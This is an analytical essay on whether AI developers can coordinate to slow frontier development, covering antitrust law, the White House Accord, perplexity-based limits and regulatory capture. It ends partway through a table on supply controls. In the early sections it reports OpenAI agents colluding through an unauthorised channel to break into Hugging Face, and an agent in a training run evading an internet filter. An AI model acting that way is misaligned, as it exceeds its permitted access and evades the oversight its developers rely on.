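According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the change, made in February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company six months ahead can pause for three months and still be first, but one level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses.

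*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by Tech Trenches, cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead.

OpenAI paused some of its training after an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts open-weight models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the break-in. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the two-week pause covered some of the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release.

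Self-interest alone can explain a pause like this. Suppose a company would take 10 units of business from its rivals by continuing, and a second accident would cost it 200 units in lawsuits and lost customers. The company then does better to pause for repairs if they lower the chance of an accident by more than 5 percentage points, whatever its rivals do.

### Nine hours on 12 September

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until the companies had common safety standards. Six days later, several company leaders seemed to agree. Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the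 frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek agreement with China while keeping its export controls. He committed Anthropic to only the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

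Nobody specified how fast AI development should go. Altman wrote that progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". A company could release a model after four months, say that it could have done so in three, and count the delay as pacing. Its rivals would have no way to check the claim.

Public statements can still help if rivals believe them, since mistrust alone could keep both sides racing in the two-developer game. But a statement that is easy to make and impossible to check does little to reduce mistrust. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that otherwise he would treat their calls as a bid for regulatory capture.

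The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused again, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also abandoned the release of a successor to its Astra model because the successor had done worse in safety tests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

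### Why rivals cannot simply agree

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering their benefits. A company may decide on its own to delay releasing models, and its rivals may follow suit, because parallel conduct alone is not an agreement. Companies risk breaking the law if they delay releases based on an understanding with one another.

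That understanding need not be written down. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled against film distributors that had each accepted a cinema chain's proposal while knowing the others had received it too, although nobody proved they had spoken to one another. A public essay inviting rivals to slow down, followed by their public assent, somewhat resembles this. The companies can reasonably answer that Amodei was largely asking governments to act, and that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition.

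Safety is a weak defence in US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that engineers could not discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that this was an argument against competition itself, and that only Congress could accept such an argument.

The car industry shows why antitrust law is strict and how it can also hinder useful agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. Fifty years later, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on stricter exhaust limits than the federal government wanted. The department investigated them too, but dropped the matter after several months. If the 1969 accusation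 was true, the first agreement harmed the public by holding back technology, whereas the second would have reduced emissions.

By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, the AI companies faced a suit of their own. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the claim that the four coordinated to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove both an agreement and a loss, and the loss may be hard to show because the companies kept releasing better models. Damages could still be large. If a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $5 a month for a year, they would lose $600 million. Antitrust law triples damages, and any one defendant could have to pay the full $1.8 billion.

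Federal officials have not offered the companies an antitrust exemption. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their positions. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier that protects incumbents. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and said any laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also issue a business-review letter stating whether it expects to challenge a company's specific plan.

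Neither would give complete protection, because guidance governs only what the agencies choose to prosecute. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, although a court might find the guidance persuasive. Only Congress can create an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes one because he thinks a few companies in one country should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

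The legal risk is greatest for the measures that would do most to sustain a slowdown.

| Step | How it would help rivals hold back | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting attacks and model faults to one another | Each can prevent the same accident | Low, if similar to the sharing of cyber threats that the agencies endorsed in 2014 |
| Announcing one's own pause | Rivals may choose to follow | Low, if the company decides alone |
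| Exchanging training plans and release dates | Each can spot cheating early | High |
| Agreeing on a common pace | Nobody gains ground by hurrying | Highest |
| Asking Congress together for a speed limit | A law would bind them all | Low |

Among AI companies, the face-to-face talks and mutual penalties that helped Ostrom's groups succeed would look to a court like evidence of a conspiracy. Governments that cut emissions together do not have this problem, because antitrust law does not forbid them from signing a treaty.

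### What the White House Accord binds

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

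- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also promise to meet to set standards, and the text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing.

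None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so a signatory could keep every promise and still race. The auditors report to the company's own board, so their findings would not reassure a rival unless the company chose to publish them. Trump's signature also would not make an agreement on pace lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even though the companies argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it.

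The Accord fits Barrett's models, in which agreements attract many members if they ask for little more than the members would do anyway. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who had implied two weeks earlier that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, called it "a significant positive step". But such controls address a real weakness. If existing methods could have prevented many of the year's incidents, as the Singapore Consensus concluded, then a company that adopts them properly makes everyone somewhat safer, however fast it develops AI.

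### A yardstick for progress

Agreeing on a limit requires some way to measure how close each developer is to it. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word. He did so in an essay that also published OpenAI's own figures, which developers normally keep secret. If a model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

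log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score means better prediction. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, it was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives several of OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of the company's own code. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI division responded with a score for one of its models on the same test data. The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

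| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI models that began regularly solving long-open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He has not set the limit, and he says he doesn't know what capabilities the last row would bring. Developers could therefore know how close they were to an agreed limit but not whether danger began before or after it. Barrett and Dannenberg's students failed under the same kind of uncertainty.

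Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens, and the terms in the formula add up to 90. Another divides it into 80 tokens, and the terms add up to 84. The second model predicted the whole passage better, but its log-perplexity is higher, at 1.05 compared with 0.90.

The measure also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress between the two models through later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have restricted almost none of that progress.

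Perplexity would work better as one of several measures than as a limit by itself. Altman linked it to the Accord, in which the companies had promised to set standards together. Microsoft's answer also showed that one company's disclosure could prompt another's, though Microsoft did not have to disclose anything else.

### 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had chosen to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

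Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check the new one. Before the essay appeared, Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month". That filing makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it also means that Anthropic made the choice weeks before announcing it. Investors didn't seem to mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, puts the rise in its shares on the day of the essay at 15.9 per cent. But index funds also had to buy the newly listed stock that day, so the essay may explain only part of the rise.

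Amodei proposed that a federal law should rest on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess and report the risks of their models.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

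The speed limit would be a waiting period. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The wait matters most when AI makes research very fast. The table gives the number of model generations a year, assuming each new model must wait before it helps build the next.

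| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four model generations a year, however fast research became, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. But the older model could keep doing research while the new one waited, so the rule would slow progress less than the table implies.

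OpenAI published its essay within hours of Amodei's, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, starting with whether people can still monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's plan relies on standards agreed between laboratories, while Amodei wants a law and says that self-regulation isn't enough. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its rivals.

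### How much of this was coordination?

Companies coordinate on pace when each holds back on condition that the others do. There is no confirmed case of frontier developers doing this in 2026. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, Anthropic's delay followed a private decision about security, and neither company required anything of its rivals. The endorsements of 12 September were parallel statements that may have changed what the companies expected of one another, but they didn't commit any company to a slower schedule.

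The companies did coordinate, or at least copy one another, on oversight and disclosure. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, Microsoft answered OpenAI's perplexity figures, and six companies signed the Accord. Even there, practice has lagged behind the promises. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reading of Amodei's essay, thezvi says that evaluators have not received fully employee-like access, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

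The companies kept releasing new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction in September. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Berkowitz found no similar change of attitude in China. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most six to 12 months behind American ones in normal circumstances.

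Releases can't show whether anyone slowed down, because a company may be launching models that it finished earlier, or moving more slowly than it could. The best evidence on speed comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, the remaining 46 weeks of a year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

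Antitrust risk probably explains part of why the companies cooperated more on oversight than on pace, since they may lawfully share information about faults but not agree on a speed. It cannot explain all of the difference, because any rival could lawfully have announced its own delay after Anthropic did, and none had publicly matched Anthropic's by the end of November.

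## Do concentrated industries write their own rules?

Rival AI companies cannot lawfully agree on a pace of development, but they can lobby together for a law that sets one, and Amodei has proposed what it should contain. A favourable rule benefits the whole industry, but somebody has to pay for the lobbying, which is easier to arrange when there are few companies.

### Why the few out-organise the many

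The economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation on this point in 1971. ProMarket (2021) traces the theory to Olson's idea that small groups of producers organise better than the public. Suppose a $10 million campaign would win an industry a rule worth $200 million, at a cost of $300 million to 200 million consumers. In an industry of five equal firms, each would gain $40 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. Each consumer would lose only $1.50, too little to make reading about the rule worthwhile.

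Stigler argues in *The theory of economic regulation* that elections do little to correct this, because voters choose one representative for every issue at once. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while hardly any of the people whose money he saved will notice. Stigler concludes that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

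Stigler's leading example was oil. Import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 each. The refiners would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new company that entered the business. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who could enter. The federal agency that regulated airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since 1938.

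Stigler's statistics were weaker than his conclusion. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on lorries where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so faced the most competition from lorries. But states also set looser limits where roads were better, as a government that wanted to protect its roads would do. He admitted that his results on the licensing of barbers, lawyers and other occupations were "not robust". A later essay in ProMarket calls the phrase "as a rule" his clearest overstatement.

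### A strict test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. Every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but it is only a prediction.

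Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

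Showing that an industry had a motive to influence its rules, or benefited from them, does not prove that it wrote them. The hardest part of the proof is often defining the public interest that the rules are supposed to serve. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring it by the laws that Congress has passed, but this doesn't help when the dispute is over what the law should be.

Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think much of the recent concern is about the opposite, "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. National regulators can weaken rules by overriding stricter state laws, as two federal banking agencies did with state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s.

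Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. It is weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with none.

### Fossil fuels

In 1989 oil companies, carmakers and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed binding cuts in emissions and stressed the uncertainties of climate science. The coalition's own technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basis for a human effect on the climate was "well established and cannot be denied". In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a publicity plan that aimed to get ordinary citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later calculated that ExxonMobil had given nearly $16 million between 1998 and 2005 to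 43 organisations that the Union accused of spreading doubt.

These documents are good evidence of intent and action, but the effect on policy is harder to establish. In notes prepared for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, the US State Department gave it part of the credit for President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. But officials may flatter their visitors, and the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. The coalition had been lobbying against binding limits for years by then, so it may have influenced that vote too.

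The sociologist Robert Brulle used federal disclosures to estimate that organisations spent just over $2 billion lobbying on climate legislation in the United States between 2000 and 2016, roughly 4 per cent of all federal lobbying spending. Fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies far outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies. These figures are only a rough guide to the money involved, because the disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each or which side it took, and they leave out most advertising and grants to think tanks.

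The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a way to distinguish supporters from opponents among the companies that lobbied on the Waxman–Markey bill. The bill would have cut US emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below by 2050, through tradable permits. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14 per cent of all federal lobbying spending in those two years.

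At the time, people could bet on whether the bill would become law. Meng and Rode tracked how each company's share price moved when the odds changed. If a company's shares fell when the bill looked likelier to pass, investors expected the company to lose from it. Combining these results with the lobbying records, they found that companies expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those expected to gain (Meng, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent (Big Think, *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*). They valued the expected climate damage from this drop at $60 billion, which implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

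Of the climate cases, this one comes closest to meeting the test. The value of the prevented damage is a measure of the public interest that others can dispute, the lobbying records show that companies acted, and the share prices show what they stood to lose. But by the same estimate, the bill had a 45 per cent chance of failing without lobbying and 58 per cent with it, so lobbying accounts for only about a fifth of the chance of failure. Meng also mentions the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party. The definition also requires repeated redirection of policy, and this case involves only one failed bill.

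Opposition also extended well beyond the fossil fuel companies. Among the companies that stood to lose, FedEx and Boeing spent the most, at $35.8 million and $27.7 million, according to McMahon. The study suggests that winning over such companies with free permits from the government could be cheaper than outspending them. emLab, the research group where Meng works, reports that giving free permits to carefully chosen companies could have made the bill more likely to pass.

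### What AI companies spend

AI companies began lobbying much later. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic had registered to lobby for the first time that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent a record $2.11 million, compared with records of $2.15 million for Nvidia and $1.53 million for OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

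Infobae's headline figure of $7.5 million comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying law's, so the figures are not strictly comparable. By the group's count, the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. That is still small beside the $700 million that companies spent on Waxman–Markey, and less than some older technology companies spend. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

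Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying totals do not show what the companies wanted or whether they got it. OpenAI discussed supervision of its models and antitrust protection for sharing information with rivals, and Anthropic discussed export controls and children's online safety. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that the companies were trying to deter regulation as much as to win government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

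Much more money went into the November 2026 elections. Two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, supported opposite approaches to AI. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
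| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Both companies say they are independent of the groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) reports that Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation of AI.

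Leading the Future's higher success rate proves little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. In its most expensive contest with Public First, it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's staff protested. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state rules that its donors opposed.

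Stigler's argument needs some adjustment for AI. In his account, an industry has a common interest and the public pays no attention. The AI companies disagreed and spent heavily against each other. The public was also paying attention, since two thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But opponents of regulation still have an advantage. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so 41 senators can block it. A dollar spent on stopping a law may therefore go further than a dollar spent on passing one.

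### How the companies influence particular laws

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews about how companies use their influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The lead researcher was a fellow at RAND, a policy research institute. The interviewees worked in government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

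The interviewers showed experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered. Experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which issues policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of the information that officials receive in 9. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protected large companies.

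The interviews show which channels experts noticed, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. They also show that the strict test is hard to apply, because the interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts differed about almost everything else.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They looked for methods of capture, such as framing public debate or evading existing law, and their abstract reports 249 instances. A list of these methods helps people notice industry influence, but a company can use every one of them and still fail to change a rule.

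While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper urging a narrow reading of which general-purpose systems counted as high-risk. *Regulation and NLP*, a 2023 paper by legal and language researchers, cites this as an example of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold for the strictest rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final Act imposed legal duties on those developers anyway.

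The Act's later history better supports the charge of capture. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying it. A year later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review. This gave the companies much of what they wanted. But the technical standards for complying with the duties were late, and a government with no interest in pleasing industry might also have waited for them.

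New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, is a similar case. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the bill required large developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to changes, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, but Hochul also wanted New York's law to resemble California's.

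Companies have also tried to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in July that this effort had failed. OpenAI favours only federal regulation, while Anthropic has supported state laws in California and New York. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would resemble what the banking agencies did to state mortgage laws.

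| | Did policy move the industry's way? | Did companies seek the change? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Only in part | Yes | Governments wanted to help their own AI companies |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Late technical standards |
| Changes to New York's law | Yes | Yes | Hochul's wish to match California |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Not by July 2026 | Yes | – |

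None of these cases yet meets all three conditions. The European delay and the New York changes come closest, because policy changed in ways companies had sought. Neither case has an estimate of how much the companies' pressure contributed or a defensible measure of what the public lost. Meng and Rode estimated both for Waxman–Markey, but nobody has done so for an AI law.

### When companies ask for rules

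Fossil fuel companies have mostly fought limits on emissions, while some AI companies have asked for limits on themselves. A strict carbon cap shrinks the market for every oil company, whereas an AI safety rule leaves most of the demand intact and may remove some competitors. The oil refiners in Stigler's example also favored a rule that helped them, import quotas that kept foreign oil out. Both industries therefore have reason to resist rules that shrink their market and to welcome rules that protect their share of it.

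A safety rule could benefit large companies if its costs are fixed, because those costs take a larger share of small companies' revenue. Suppose testing, audits and on-site evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, and half of revenue for one with $100 million. If the rule drove out enough small rivals to bring the large company 1 per cent more business, its sales would rise by $200 million. With a profit margin of 50 per cent, it would earn an extra $100 million, leaving it $50 million better off after paying the cost of the rule.

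This is the reasoning behind Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, goes further, arguing that pacing would let unprofitable companies cut their spending on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. It compares the plan with nineteenth-century railways' support for published rates, which made it easier to catch cartel members that secretly cut prices. The article suggests that the real targets are open-weight models, which sell for less and often come from China. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

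The White House Accord raises the same worry. The newsletter AI Central argues that the accord's four layers of control match departments the signatories already have, so a law based on them would require little new work from the signatories and burden developers that lack such departments. Open-weight developers object that a law requiring every developer to withdraw its model when something went wrong would in effect ban open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

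*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law paper, warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public often depend on the largest companies for expertise and may end up writing rules that suit those companies.

### Why a moat can still be worth having

A rule that helps large companies may also protect the public. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, makes this point, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones, but few people would conclude that companies should sell untested medicines. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many small banks to close.

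Suppose an AI safety rule costs customers $3 billion a year through higher prices and less choice, and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A reduction of 1 percentage point would prevent $10 billion of damage a year on average, leaving the public well ahead even if the leading companies profit too. A reduction of only 0.1 points would prevent $1 billion, so the public would be better off without the rule. The rule breaks even at 0.3 points. The size of the incumbents' gain does not enter this calculation, so evidence that a rule protects them from competition is not enough to determine whether the rule is worthwhile.

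The technology industry's record also gives some reason to doubt the cartel charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It expects at least as much pressure from other groups, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, who may want a regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

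Governments can reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting small ones or paying for their safety tests. The threshold in the New York bill is $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information. But an exemption is risky when safety depends on the least careful developer, since a small company may release a dangerous model as easily as a large one. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, but would also bring back the burden the exemption was meant to remove. Public funding for tests avoids this problem, but taxpayers then bear a cost the developer created.

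### Separating the two readings

A company that wants safety and a company that wants protection from competitors may both support the same law, so the useful evidence of their motives comes from proposals on which their interests differ.

One such proposal is an exemption for small developers, which a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would oppose. Anthropic has supported the laws in California and New York, whose main duties fall only on large developers. This counts against the view that Anthropic supports regulation to keep out competitors, although companies that small may not be the rivals it fears.

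Amodei's proposed waiting period is also hard to explain as an attempt to build a moat. The company whose AI speeds up its own research the most would lose the most from it, and followers would have more time to catch up. If Anthropic leads, as Amodei claims, the rule would hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But a company that expected to lose its lead might favor a rule that slowed everyone else.

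The treatment of open-weight models would be more revealing. A company concerned with safety should accept the release of models that cannot do serious harm, however much business they take from it, while a company seeking protection from competitors would look for reasons to restrict those models too. Anthropic's proposed capability thresholds could serve either purpose, depending on where Congress set them and who measured the models. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy.

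Meng and Rode's method could provide a test that does not rely on stated motives. As a federal bill moved through Congress, researchers could compare its odds of passing with the share prices of large developers and their smaller competitors. If investors expected the bill to protect large developers from competition, better odds of passing would raise the share prices of the large companies and lower those of the small ones. The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November cannot serve as such a test, because Congress had no bill to vote on.

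## Can controls on supply replace agreement among users?

A government that cannot get users or developers to accept limits can try to restrict the supply of the fuel or advanced chips they depend on. Both have far fewer producers than users. If those producers cut supply, users have to use less, whether or not they agreed to. How well this works depends on how quickly other producers make up the shortfall.

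### How much of a cut lasts

Suppose a few small oil-producing countries withhold 1 per cent of the world's oil. The price rises until supply and demand match again, as buyers use less and other producers pump more. Economists measure these responses with elasticities. If the price rises by 1 per cent, a demand elasticity of 0.5 means buyers use 0.5 per cent less, and a supply elasticity of 0.5 means producers supply 0.5 per cent more.

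Let *d* be the demand elasticity, *s* the supply elasticity of the other producers, and *x* the percentage rise in price. The two responses have to make up the missing 1 per cent:

*dx* + *sx* = 1

World consumption falls by *dx*, so the share of the cut that lasts is

*d* / (*d* + *s*).

The rest is leakage.

| Demand elasticity | Others' supply elasticity | Rise in price | Share of the cut that lasts |
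|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | one half |
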